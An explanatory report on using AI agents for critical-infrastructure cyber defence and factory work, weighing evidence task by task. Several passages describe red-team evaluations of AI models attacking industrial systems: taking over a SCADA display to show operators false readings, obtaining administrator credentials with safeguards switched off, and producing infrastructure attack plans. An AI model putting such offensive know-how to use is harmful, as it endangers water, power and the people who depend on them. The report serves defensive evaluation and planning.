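# AI agents for critical infrastructure cyber defence and manufacturing: deploying them safely and judging the evidence

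## What the agents are and the systems they would act on

An AI agent is software in which an AI model repeatedly observes a situation, decides what to do and acts through other programs, without a person directing each step. Governments and companies are developing such agents for two kinds of industrial work. In the cyber defence of critical infrastructure (power, water, telecommunications and the other systems that everyday life depends on), an agent would look for attackers and help to stop them. In manufacturing, it would help to plan production, run machines and predict breakdowns, so that a factory produces more with the same resources. Both uses raise much the same questions because the agent's decisions can end up moving physical equipment. The computers and networks that monitor and control such equipment are called operational technology (OT), as opposed to the information technology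 (IT) of offices. A mistake that may lose data or money in an office network may, in OT, cut off a town's water, wreck a turbine or injure someone.

Attackers already use AI agents. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has responded to numerous incidents in which intruders used them, some at critical infrastructure organisations, according to its bulletin *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026). The intruders' techniques were familiar, but the agents let them work faster and attack more targets at once. The bulletin uses the term "super intelligence" agents, which is a new name for the same technology. Executive Gov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* reports that an executive order of 29 September 2026 tells US executive agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

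### How an agent works

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in response to a prompt. The model alone can only produce text, so developers add tools (programs it can call, for instance to search a log or block a network address), a memory of what has happened so far, a written goal, and permissions that determine what the agent's accounts can reach and change. An ordinary program connects these parts. It sends the model the goal, the memory and the latest observation. If the model replies with a request to use a tool, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the memory and sends everything back to the model. This loop repeats until the model replies that it has finished or the run reaches a limit on time or steps.

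Permissions belong outside the model, in the organisation's user accounts and network rules. The model can generate any request, but those accounts and rules determine which requests are carried out.

Suppose that at 2:40 a.m. a contractor's account logs in to a water utility's remote-access server from an address it has never used. The monitoring system passes the alert to an agent whose goal is to investigate suspicious logins and contain intrusions. The alert also records that the contractor's session has opened a connection to an engineering workstation, from which staff can reprogram the controller at a pumping station. This first observation is not enough to act on, so the model retrieves the maintenance schedule and the account's history. No job is scheduled for the night. The account's earlier logins were all on weekdays, and tonight somebody entered a wrong one-time code three times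 before getting in.

An innocent explanation is still possible, such as an emergency call-out that nobody entered in the schedule, but a stolen password now looks more likely. The model can recommend waiting, phoning the duty engineer, suspending the account or cutting the workstation off from the network. It has permission to suspend contractor accounts but not to act on anything closer to the pumps. It therefore requests the suspension, the joining program carries it out, and the duty engineer receives a summary with advice to check the controller. The next observation shows that the session has closed but the workstation is still sending traffic to the controller. The cycle begins again, this time with a decision about equipment that moves water.

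In January 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body, described agents in similar terms when it asked industry for advice on securing them. According to Collins's (2026) summary of the request, *NIST Requesting Industry Input on Security Risks, Safeguards for Agentic AI*, agents can plan and take actions that affect real-world systems, and organisations can deploy them with little or no human oversight.

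### What plants already run

Industrial sites have had automation for decades, but hardly any of it fits this description. The most common kind is a fixed program that an engineer writes for a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer that reads sensors and drives motors and valves. For example, the program might start a pump when the level in a tank falls below two metres and stop it when the level reaches four. The same inputs always give the same output, and another engineer can read the program and predict what it will do.

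The fullest official guidance on AI in these settings was published jointly in December 2025 by CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC). Seven other agencies, from the United States and five allied countries, collaborated on it. The guidance defines AI broadly enough to include even fixed control programs and traditional statistical models (which fit a formula to data under stated assumptions about how the data behave). But its advice concentrates on machine learning, language models and agents, because they pose harder safety and security problems.

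A machine-learning system learns its rule from examples. Given years of vibration readings from pumps that later failed and pumps that did not, it can estimate which pump will fail next. The estimate may be wrong and the reasons for it obscure, but the output is only a number or a label, which a person or a fixed program then uses. A language model can read and produce almost any text, so unlike the vibration model, it can read a maintenance note, a log and a manual together. It is also less predictable. Developers usually build some randomness into its replies, as CISA and ASD's ACSC point out, and it can produce plausible falsehoods. Given the same evidence, the agent at the water utility might suspend the account tonight but only watch it tomorrow.

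An agent chooses its next action based on what it has just observed, then carries that action out. Some agents combine other kinds of machine learning and contain no language model, while many language models only answer questions and so are not agents. An engineer can list every response of a fixed program in advance, but an agent can combine permitted actions in an order that nobody wrote down.

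### An industrial site from the sensors up

Engineers commonly use the Purdue model to group a site's equipment into levels, from the machinery up to the business offices. The right-hand column below follows the examples that CISA and ASD's ACSC give for each level. The waterworks is added for illustration.

| Level | What is there | At a waterworks | Uses of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, and the motors and valves that act on the process | Tank gauge, chlorine sensor, pumps | Source of data for training models and for spotting large deviations |
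| 1: local controllers | PLCs and remote terminal units, which do a similar job at outlying sites | The PLC that starts and stops the pumps | Small ready-trained models in some modern controllers, for spotting local anomalies, balancing loads or keeping to a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) systems, distributed control systems, operators' screens | The control-room display of levels and flows | Predictive models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert the operator |
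| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management systems and historians, the databases of past readings | Years of pump and pressure records | Forecasts of maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office IT and company-wide analysis | Billing, email, security monitoring | Language models and agents for office workflows; joint analysis of OT and IT data to find threats |

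A command normally travels down this stack. An operator at level 2 sets a new target for the tank, and the PLC at level 1 receives it and runs the pump at level 0. The gauge reading then travels back up through the same levels.

Predictive machine learning mostly occupies levels 0 to 3. Language models mostly sit at levels 4 and 5, often working on data that the site has exported from the OT network. The agencies' examples mix established uses with potential ones, so nobody should read the table as a census of what plants actually run. Still, recent US projects fit the same pattern. The Department of Energy reports that C2E2, a project with Sandia National Laboratories, detected and located cyber threats with 95% accuracy and cut the preparation of energy-system data from about two months to a few hours. Language models have yet to come into it: according to Executive Gov's *DOE Advances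 AI Cybersecurity for Critical Infrastructure*, the team plans to explore them over the coming year, for writing impact assessments that security staff can easily use. (The accuracy figure is the department's own, and an operator could not work out from it alone how many alarms would be false.)

MeriTalk's *DOE, Laboratories Turning to AI to Secure Electric Grid* (2026) reports that Argonne National Laboratory and other laboratories have an AI model of the power grid that, in demonstration projects, did computations 4,000 times faster than most utilities can. The model analyses the grid but does not operate it. SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026) describes a trial in which state and local governments and infrastructure organisations use OpenAI's technology to find weaknesses in their systems and decide which to fix first. In all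 these projects, the AI informs people who then act.

An agent for cyber defence would probably sit at the top of the stack too, since the agencies place autonomous defence of both OT and IT at levels 4 and 5. To stop an attack on a PLC, it would have to cross the boundaries the utility built to keep intruders out. CISA and ASD's ACSC prefer designs in which the OT network pushes data out and the AI system has no standing access back in, so an agent could detect an attack at a pumping station but could not act to stop it.

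### Why OT differs from IT

A waterworks has to keep supplying water, and many chemical and metal processes cannot stop abruptly without damage. Operators therefore save software updates for planned shutdowns, which may be a year or more apart, whereas an office can shut down a server and update it overnight. Known weaknesses in the software stay open between shutdowns. Operators also have good reason to test each update first, since a faulty one could halt the plant.

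The age of the equipment makes this worse, because plants keep controllers for decades and some equipment will never receive another update. MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology* describes guidance in which the US National Security Agency acknowledges that old or specialised OT may not support the security controls that are routine in enterprise IT. This leaves an agent with more to defend. It also has less to work with, because older equipment often lacks standard data formats and spare computing power, so the agent may get a limited and patchy view of the process it is supposed to protect.

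Today's agents are too slow for some jobs, such as holding the pressure in a pipe steady, but fast enough for others, such as suspending an account. A PLC typically reads its inputs, runs its program and sets its outputs many times a second. A language model tends to need seconds for a single reply, and longer when it calls tools or runs in a distant data centre. How much this delay matters varies by sector and task, and CISA and ASD's ACSC note that it matters most where the AI takes an active part in control.

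An office can often get by for a while without its computers, or send people home, but few industrial operators appear able to run fully by hand for long. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, cites an industry coalition's report, which draws on a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours. These are people's estimates of their own organisations, and some of the others might sustain partial operations. Even so, a defensive step that takes the control system offline for several days could cause much of the disruption the attacker intended.

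### Safety, security, reliability and assurance

Discussions of AI in industry use the terms safety, functional safety and security loosely, which causes much confusion. Safety is freedom from conditions that can kill or injure people, damage property or harm the environment. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control and protection equipment working correctly. The joint guidance uses "safety" on its own to mean only functional safety. Security is the protection of information and systems against unauthorised access, disclosure, disruption, change or destruction. Its usual aims are confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the data), integrity (nobody can improperly alter the data) and availability (authorised people can get the data when they need to).

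Reliability is how consistently a system does what it is supposed to do, under stated conditions and over a stated time. A reliable system can still be dangerous, as when a pump consistently follows a wrong instruction. A machine that shuts down at every disturbance may be safe but of little use. Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system has the properties its owner claims for it. Two identical agents can differ in assurance if one has been through a year of trials and the other has not been tested.

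AI fits existing practice worst in assurance. Functional safety engineers plan for components to fail and can set limits on how often they may, because they know a great deal about how valves and relays break. There is no comparable body of knowledge for a language model reading a log. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Cybersecurity Dive that today's standards assume "infallible mechanical and electrical components combined with fallible human operators". "Infallible" is too strong, but a language model does not fail like a relay, and Lohn says it does not always fail like a person either. Nick Reese of Optica Labs, which stress-tests AI, said in the same article that most testing measures the model's performance, and that he wanted assurance at the point where people and the system interact.

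At the water utility, the workstation is still sending traffic to the pumping station's controller. The obvious security measure is to block the controller's network connection, which would stop the intruder from sending more commands but also cut off the tank levels, pump states and chlorine readings that the control-room screen receives over the same connection. The operator would then see blanks or, worse, the last values to arrive before the block. Meanwhile, the controller would keep running its program. If the intruder has already altered that program, the altered version would stay in operation, and the one person who might have noticed its effects could no longer see them.

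The right choice depends on what the controller does when it loses contact, whether separate protection equipment would stop an overdose of chlorine, how many hours of water the tank holds, and how soon a technician can reach the site. None of this is in the security log, so an agent that sees only the log could judge the intruder well and still make a terrible decision about the water.

Speed is the main argument for letting an agent decide anyway. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) describes agent-driven intrusions that go from first foothold to stolen data in minutes. It quotes Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems as saying that an alert can arrive in seconds, but "the decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour". Roth himself concludes instead that organisations should reduce what attackers can reach. Some of that hour is surely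 delay, but people also spend part of it finding out about the tank, the technician and the protection equipment. An agent can safely save that part only if people have worked out the answers beforehand and given them to it.

### The NIST and MITRE centres

On 22 December 2025 the US agency NIST announced a total of $20 million for a programme of two AI Economic Security Centers, one for the productivity of US manufacturing and one for defending critical infrastructure against cyberthreats. The centres are meant to drive the development and adoption of AI "agents" in their fields and to develop ways of evaluating the technology. In the same announcement, NIST planned up to $70 million over five years for a separate institute on AI and resilient manufacturing, so the centres' funding is modest by comparison.

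MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, operates both centres. MITRE (2025) assigned the infrastructure centre to detect threats in real time, automate responses, predict failures and analyse large volumes of data for new risks. The manufacturing centre's aims of efficiency, quality and innovation were less specific. A MITRE director hoped for an "exponential impact" in both fields within three years, according to CyberScoop's *NIST, MITRE announce $20 million research effort on AI cybersecurity*. In the same article, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warned that technologists too often build such centres for other technologists. He wanted water and power operators to have a real say because they, not the AI developers, would answer to Congress if something went wrong.

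On 4 August 2026 NIST placed the centres within the Genesis Mission, a White House initiative that aims to use AI to double the productivity of US science and engineering within ten years. Each centre's work is now a two-year sprint meant to produce results ready for industrial use and methods that other sites can copy. The manufacturing centre is to use robotics and autonomous systems with a "human in the loop", and has begun a project on drone production. The infrastructure centre is to speed up the arrival of agents for "ultra-high-speed" detection and remediation of threats to power grids, telecommunications, water treatment, finance and healthcare, and NIST's description of this work does not mention a human in the loop.

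The August release also leaves out the technology evaluations that NIST had promised in December, and it contains no test results from either centre. The drone project's target is a tenfold increase in production capability within two years. NIST named no project, participating utility or measure of success for the infrastructure centre.

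## Choosing cyber defence tasks for an agent

The usual argument for giving defence work to agents is speed. If an attacker's agent can cross a network in minutes, people who need an hour to decide will respond too late. For industrial sites, the most striking evidence comes from a laboratory test by Booz Allen Hamilton, a US consultancy and defence contractor, which published the results on 6 October 2026. In Chantilly, Virginia, the firm built a mock manufacturing plant from hundreds of devices, including real controllers, a SCADA platform, a motor drive and a robotic arm. It divided the network into zones, as a working factory would, and set AI models to attack it. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that the models reached all eight objectives. In one case, a model was operating among the control systems just over 16 minutes after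 it broke through the network's outer defences.

The models started with the boundaries of the subnetworks and some general directions, but no source code or engineering documents. In the test of the SCADA platform, a model first altered the wrong version of the operators' display, with no visible effect. It then listed the live sessions, found a version it could edit and took over the full screen in the control room. The model also found that one SCADA gateway already had logged-in connections to 14 OT devices, including every PLC the model had identified. From that gateway, an intruder could send commands to the controllers while showing the operators false readings.

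People approved every exploit (a technique that takes advantage of a weakness) and every action that could move equipment, so the models did not attack on their own. *The Factory Is Still Running*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, points out that Booz Allen did not name the models and chose both the objectives and the environment. It adds that only independent replication could establish how widely the results apply. The 16-minute figure comes from one run.

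Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in the result. Its *Cyber-Physical Defense Operations* advertises OT security services together with the Chantilly laboratory, and Help Net Security's *Booz Allen's Vellox brings AI vs. AI defense to protect critical infrastructure* (2026) lists a forthcoming product for containing and repairing intrusions autonomously. This interest does not make the result wrong, and the sales pitch is weaker because the models mostly used default passwords and the equipment's own protocols, as a skilled engineer could have done. They saved time and specialist labour but hardly needed to invent anything.

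The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has more systematic figures because it repeats each attack and reports the failures too. It uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One range, "The Last Ones", involves a 32-step attack on a company's office network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Another, "Cooling Tower", involves a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

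When AISI first tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, the model completed the office range in three of ten attempts and the industrial range, Cooling Tower, in none. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* explains that the model got stuck in the IT part of Cooling Tower, so the failure is little evidence of its skill with industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model completed the office range six times out of ten and Cooling Tower three times. Neither range had active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms.

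In December 2026, AISI published results from a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a research company's network. Specialists had hardened the network, and the range's designers planted no route for an attacker to find. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra obtained the administrator's credential for the research systems in every completed run. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded every time but took a median of 42.6 hours, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a router fault gave them a better starting position than intended. Automated protection ran on the computers, but no person or AI responded to its alarms.

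The 16-minute run went through a plant with default passwords, while the 15-hour runs went through a hardened network. This is what one would expect if ordinary precautions slow attacks down, but the tests also used different models, networks and goals, so the ratio of the two times doesn't measure the value of good security. A 15-hour attack gives the people on shift several chances to catch it, provided that something raises an alarm. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but cautioned that it did not prove a model could evade a capable security team.

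### Where defenders lose time

A defender's response time includes the time needed to notice the intruder, work out what is happening, get permission and act. Booz Allen's *Reimagining Cyber for a Faster Fight*, which reports research for one of the firm's own products, puts the time from the first alert to an incident commander's approval at 45 minutes. The automated attackers in its test needed six minutes to take over the whole domain, the system that manages an organisation's accounts and computers. On those numbers, approval would come 39 minutes after the takeover. But the test used office-style IT, and the 45 minutes exclude any delay before the first alert.

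In OT, it can take far longer for anyone to realise there is a problem. *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI* (Lee, 2026) gives figures from Dragos, the industrial security company Lee runs. The industry took 42 days on average to detect and contain ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation's systems until it pays, but organisations with comprehensive OT monitoring took five days.

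An agent that eliminated an hour's wait for approval would shorten the 42-day (1,008-hour) average by about 0.1%, and the five-day average by less than 1%. This comparison slightly understates the value of fast containment, because an intrusion stopped in its first hour may never become a ransomware case and so never enter the average. But an agent can stop an intrusion in its first hour only if something detects it within that hour.

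Repairs take even longer. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Warns of AI-Enabled Cyberthreats* summarises Booz Allen's view that security teams need days to clean up an incident and weeks to roll out patches, while attackers in 2025 needed under 30 minutes on average to spread from the first system they entered. OT operators, who save updates for planned shutdowns, can take a year or more to patch. An agent's value therefore depends heavily on which of these delays it shortens.

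### Making the inventory

Defenders need to know what is on a network before they can protect it. An agent could build an inventory of devices from recorded traffic, configuration files, purchase records and maintenance notes, match entries that refer to the same device, and ask staff about the gaps. Language models suit this work because much of the evidence is in prose or inconsistent spreadsheets.

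Martin Riley of the UK security company Bridewell considers knowing which devices are on the network the largest challenge in industrial control systems. In Computer Weekly's *AI makes debut in Bridewell cyber security in CNI report*, he says that engineers can explain exactly how their safety equipment works but not how many devices are on the network behind it. He thinks the remedy is equipment that can listen to the network safely, followed by ordinary data work rather than AI. He is right at least about the need to listen, because an agent cannot list a device that has left no trace in its data. Probing the network for silent devices is risky because some old controllers stop working when they receive unexpected messages.

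Booz Allen's attackers provide indirect evidence that models would be good at the rest. One model noticed a protective relay, which trips breakers when it senses an electrical fault, broadcasting the same unanswered request once a second. The model recognised the relay as safety-critical and worked out how to impersonate the device it was trying to reach. A defender would want to know this before an attacker did. But the firm's eight objectives were attacks, which need only one usable device, so they did not measure how many devices the models overlooked. This matters for defence because a defender needs to find every device. An operator could easily measure it by having an engineer walk round one building and compare the devices there with the agent's list. The list is seldom urgent, so staff can correct it before anyone relies on it.

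### Finding flaws

*Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI tried flaw-finding agents on its own systems. For two weeks, staff used several models to search a staging version of their research platform, a separate copy with the same defences but no real data. The models found several serious mistakes in the set-up. One finding was a five-step route by which an ordinary user could reach other people's work and data, and the engineers thought routine review would probably have missed it. One model found this route for under £150 in tokens, the units of text that developers charge for.

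Giving a model the source code to review took the staff the least preparation but the most work afterwards. The model reported more serious flaws than the other methods did, but many were less serious than it claimed, impossible to exploit or already blocked elsewhere in the code, and only the most experienced engineers could sort them. Running an agent inside the staging copy took more preparation but gave more conclusive findings, because the agent had to make an attack work. A utility with one control engineer should probably not start with source code review, because that engineer would spend the week sorting through false reports.

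Few plants have a complete replica on which to test attacks. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) manages a US government laboratory with simulated industrial sites for CISA. Researchers there used ALOHA, a system that reconstructs attacks, adapts them to a site's equipment and repeats them to find gaps in the site's defences. In a simulation of a water treatment plant, defending against an attack of more than 100 steps took three hours, according to PNNL (2026), whereas most systems would have needed weeks just to reconstruct the attack. That is a large reduction in preparation time, although the estimate of weeks comes from PNNL's own description of usual practice.

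Such tools also help protect rare equipment. In *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*, Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security, which sells security services, told Alspach (2026) that there might be only a dozen of some systems in the world, each vital to the town that owns it. Security companies could not justify a product for so few customers. He argues that agents make it practical for defenders to build protection for these systems, but also for attackers to study them.

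The choice of model matters a great deal here. Frenos, an OT security company, tested ten models on information it supplied about water and power systems. Three commercial models produced workable attack plans in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. The best non-American open-weight model (one whose files are published for anyone to run) did so in 36.2% of attempts, and the best American one in 5.2%. Defenders can use such plans to decide which weakness to fix first.

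Operators who refuse to send their network plans to an outside company would need to run an open-weight model on their own computers, so they may get a much weaker assistant. The gap is hard to check because Frenos did not name the models. Even the best models sometimes left out essential steps or assumed access they did not have.

### Writing patches and waiting to install them

The largest public test of automatic patching was the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition that DARPA, the US military's research agency, concluded in August 2025. In the final, seven teams' systems had to work without human help on open-source programs where the organisers had planted flaws. A system earned points for proving a flaw was real with an input that triggered it. It earned more points for a patch that stopped the input from triggering the flaw and left the program's other functions intact.

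DARPA reports that the systems together found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11. The average cost was about $152 per task. No single system did all this, but the result is good evidence that software can find and repair flaws at a price an ordinary company could pay. The models these systems used are now more than a year old.

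The competitors had the source code, a way to rebuild the program and tests to run on it. A water utility usually has none of these for its PLCs' built-in software, which belongs to the manufacturer. The utility can change the control program its own engineers wrote, but it needs a tank and pumps, or a faithful simulation of them, to test a change properly.

Suppose a flaw in a pumping-station controller becomes known on 29 March and the manufacturer issues a correct patch on 10 May. To install it, the utility has to restart the controller, and the pumps must stop or run by hand during the restart. Engineers first test the patch on a spare unit, in case it slows the program or breaks the connection to the control room. If the controller has a safety function, they must also show again that this function works. Someone then has to visit the site with a copy of the old version in case the update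 fails. The utility does this work during its annual shutdown in the last week of April, which it has just missed, so the patch waits for more than eleven months.

If an agent had written the patch in an hour, the utility might have finished its tests in time for this year's shutdown and saved almost a year. If the flaw had been discovered in July, the agent would have saved no time, because the patch would have waited until the same week in April either way. Faster patch-writing therefore saves a plant a lot of time occasionally, but usually almost none. An agent that prepared the tests and the installation plan might help more often, because the same few engineers have to do both before every shutdown.

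The wait is also getting more dangerous. Attackers can use AI to analyse a patch and work out which flaw it closes, as experts told Alspach, so each update that a supplier publishes gives them clues against the sites that cannot install it yet. Meanwhile the attackers' models improve. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that leading models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. If that pace held, the length would grow almost sixfold between one annual shutdown and the next. (AISI derived the trend from narrow tasks, most of them short, and does not offer it as a forecast.)

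Some equipment will never receive a patch. Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy, a supplier to the industry, expects many companies to drop support for older versions of their software to secure newer ones. Writing in POWER, he treats this year's break-ins by agents that AI developers were testing as near-misses for infrastructure. He recommends protections around the weak device, such as firewalls, network segmentation and lists that restrict which programs can run. An agent could draft a firewall rule that blocks the one type of message a flaw depends on, and engineers could test it against recorded traffic without touching the controller. If a plant's next shutdown is far off, drafting such a rule is probably a better use of the agent than working on a patch.

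### Sorting alerts and investigating them

Security teams usually get more alerts than they can examine. An agent can read each one, look up the account and device involved, and either close the alert or pass it to a person with a summary. Many organisations already use AI for similar work. In Bridewell's survey of 600 UK infrastructure security professionals, 36% said their organisations used AI to automate incident response and 35% said theirs used it to hunt for threats, according to Computer Weekly. Bridewell sells security services, and its survey did not test how well the AI worked.

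An agent can sort alerts only if another system raises them. During the search of its own platform, AISI found that a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, so with that system alone, even a perfect sorting agent would have had no alerts to sort. A more advanced system detected some of the activity, such as repeated attempts to take on other accounts' credentials.

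OT makes this harder, because an attacker there can use legitimate commands. The agents in Booz Allen's test became less conspicuous when they used the equipment's native protocols and trusted connections, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), a Greek account of the study. A command to stop a pump looks much the same whether it comes from a hijacked gateway or an operator. To tell the two apart, an agent would need to know who was on shift and whether anyone had a reason to stop the pump. Operators can test an agent on last year's alerts, whose outcomes they know, and count the real incidents that it would have closed.

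Investigation begins once an alert looks real. The agent has to establish where the intruder came in, what they reached and whether they are still there. ExCyTIn-Bench, which Microsoft researchers published in 2025, tests this with 589 questions about eight simulated attacks. Agents answer by searching 57 tables of security logs, and earn partial credit for following part of the chain of evidence. The models averaged 0.249 out of 1, and the best reached 0.368. These scores are poor, but the models are now old and later ones very likely score higher.

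Better models will not fix the benchmark's other limit, which is that its logs came from a cloud service. An OT investigator must often explain a physical event, such as a tank that overflowed. Lee writes that many operators cannot do this today, because they did not record what happened in their OT or relied on IT monitoring that does not cover it. Existing records may also be false. In Booz Allen's test, a model identified a way to make the operators' screens show false data, and an investigating agent that read from the same gateway would receive that false data too. The agent needs at least one source that the intruder could not alter, perhaps a separate flow meter or a technician who looks at the tank.

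### Containing the intruder

Speed is most valuable here because every minute may bring the intruder closer to the controllers. According to ExecutiveBiz's summary, Booz Allen proposes letting software act immediately within limits that people have approved in advance, for example by isolating a machine, blocking traffic or withdrawing an account's access. But at a plant, choosing the wrong one of these actions can do as much damage as the attacker.

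Booz Allen has also tested decoys, which are false credentials and services that exist only to attract intruders. The system monitors what an attacker does with them and then triggers existing controls, such as a firewall block. In controlled tests with AI attackers and a two-hour limit, Booz Allen reports that coordinated use of these decoys cut the attackers' coverage by more than 95%. However, the vendor was testing its own method, and attackers who expect decoys may behave differently. Decoys still suit OT well because legitimate users have no reason to touch them, which makes an alarm much more likely to be real, and because they don't control physical equipment.

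Researchers have studied autonomous containment mainly in simulators. The best-known examples are the CAGE challenges, which a defence research partnership of five English-speaking countries began in 2021. In the second challenge, a defending agent protects a small simulated network against an intruder. At each turn it can inspect a machine, remove malicious software, restore a machine from a clean copy or set up a decoy. The agent loses points for every machine the attacker controls and far more if the attacker disrupts a key operational server. It also loses a point for restoring a machine, because that interrupts people's work. Many entrants used reinforcement learning, in which a program plays through thousands of simulated attacks and gradually favours the actions that lose the fewest points.

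A design like this allows fair comparison between agents because they all face the same attacker in the same network. It also penalises disruption, which many security tests leave out. But the designers set that penalty once, and the agent learns to defend a network where it never changes. At a waterworks, cutting off a pumping station may do almost no harm when the tank is full and a great deal six hours later. An agent can therefore excel in the simulation and still learn the wrong trade-off for the plant, because it would need a simulator that includes the tank to learn the right one.

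### Recovering

After an attack, staff have to decide which machines they can trust and restore the process in a safe order. An ordinary program can compare the code running in each controller with the last approved copy. An agent could also check each difference against the maintenance records and show engineers which changes a colleague made and which ones the records don't explain. It could then draft the order of restoration for them to correct.

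This is plausible, but the evidence for it in OT is thin. The best-supported advice is about preparation. According to InfoCom, Booz Allen's study recommends keeping tested backups of controller programs, settings and operator displays, and practising restoring them. Without those backups, an agent has no clean copy to compare against or restore. Recovery time does matter, since an attack in 2026 took a UK gas-turbine plant offline for four days. But much of that time goes on physical work. After a clean program is back in the controller, staff still have to deal with any overdose of chlorine in the tank and check that the valves are in the positions shown on the screen.

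### The case for seeing the network first

Lee thinks much of the industry is adopting AI too early. He wants operators to install monitoring designed for OT before they adopt much more AI, and to keep the ability to run without it. He argues that attackers linked to states are already mapping how industrial processes work at sites whose owners do not monitor for them. AI adds another layer of automatic decisions to systems that these owners already fail to understand. When something then goes wrong, they cannot tell whether the cause is an attack, a malfunction or a mistake by the AI.

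His main evidence, the contrast between five days and 42, is weaker than it looks because organisations that can afford comprehensive monitoring can probably also afford more staff, better backups and stricter access rules, any of which would shorten an incident. Lee also has a commercial interest, since Dragos sells OT monitoring. Even so, the mechanism he describes hardly needs statistical support, because every agent in the tasks above, from the one that lists devices to the one that isolates them, works from records of network activity.

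The way intruders get in also supports his view. Doc McConnell of Finite State, a former CISA branch chief, told Alspach that many OT attacks don't require particularly novel techniques, and that AI mainly lets attackers carry out ordinary attacks faster and in greater numbers. Equipment exposed to the internet, weak passwords and poorly divided networks remain the central risks. In January 2026, an intruder at a water utility serving the Monterrey area of Mexico used Claude to explore the network and identify a route towards the industrial systems, but Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached them.

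Attackers have disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states within about six months, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and nobody has publicly attributed those attacks to AI. A utility doesn't need an agent to take a controller off the public internet or change its default password. In one run in Booz Allen's laboratory, a simple local setting stopped a model from starting a motor remotely.

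Lee's argument still leaves useful work for an agent while the utility is installing sensors. The agent can help compile the inventory and can look for exposed devices and default passwords. The argument counts most against letting an agent contain intrusions at a site where they can't yet be detected. Once a site has good monitoring and has closed the easy ways in, waiting for a decision accounts for a larger share of the remaining delay, so an agent's speed becomes a stronger reason to use one.

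Agents have found and repaired flaws in realistic tests with countable results. The evidence is strongest for this work, but speed matters least there because plants can seldom install the repairs quickly. Speed matters most in containing attacks, where the evidence comes from simulators and from companies that sell the product. The ratings below are judgements for a typical plant, ordered by how much it would gain if the task took minutes instead of days.

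| Task | Benefit from speed | Strength of evidence | Main gap in OT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containing | Very high, if detection is also fast | Weak: CAGE simulations and vendor tests | Simulators that include the physical process and the changing cost of disruption |
| Investigating | High | Moderate for cloud logs, weak for OT | Explaining physical events when some readings may be false |
| Sorting alerts | High | Weak: wide adoption, few public measurements | Real attacks that use legitimate commands and raise no alert |
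| Recovering | High, but physical work limits it | Very weak | Trials of restoring real controllers from backups |
| Finding flaws | Moderate | Strong for ordinary software and cloud systems, moderate for simulated plants | False reports per real flaw, and the engineers' time to sort them |
| Writing patches | Usually low, occasionally very high | Strong for open-source software | Access to the manufacturer's code, testing and the wait for a shutdown |
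| Making the inventory | Low | Indirect: attacking models map networks well | The share of devices that the agent misses |

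## Choosing manufacturing tasks and measuring the gain

Agents in a factory usually don't have to act faster than an intruder, so the case for using one depends on whether the plant makes more good products, or the same number with less material, energy and labour. The candidate tasks differ in how directly they affect the machinery. A planner can correct a bad schedule before any machine moves, but can't undo a robot arm's movement.

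Most published results come from older machine learning models trained for a single job, such as predicting when a bearing will fail, rather than from agents built on language models. A manager who reads that "AI" raised a factory's output should find out which kind it was, because a model that predicts bearing failures well is weak evidence that an agent can organise a maintenance department.

### Planning and scheduling

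Many factories already schedule their work with an optimiser, a program that searches for the quickest or cheapest order of jobs under rules a planner has entered. A good optimiser can often prove how close its answer is to the best possible one, which a language model can't do, so it would be odd to have the model write the schedule itself. The model can help more with the work around the optimiser. Suppose a supplier emails that a resin delivery will arrive on Thursday instead of Tuesday. An agent could read the email, find the orders that need the resin, enter the new date, run the optimiser again and show the planner which customers would have to wait.

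Few public tests cover this work, and the nearest evidence comes from maintenance planning. *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on industrial maintenance, including 36 tasks that involved work orders, which tell technicians what to repair and when. Two smaller models that handled sensor data well completed only two and seven of these 36 tasks.

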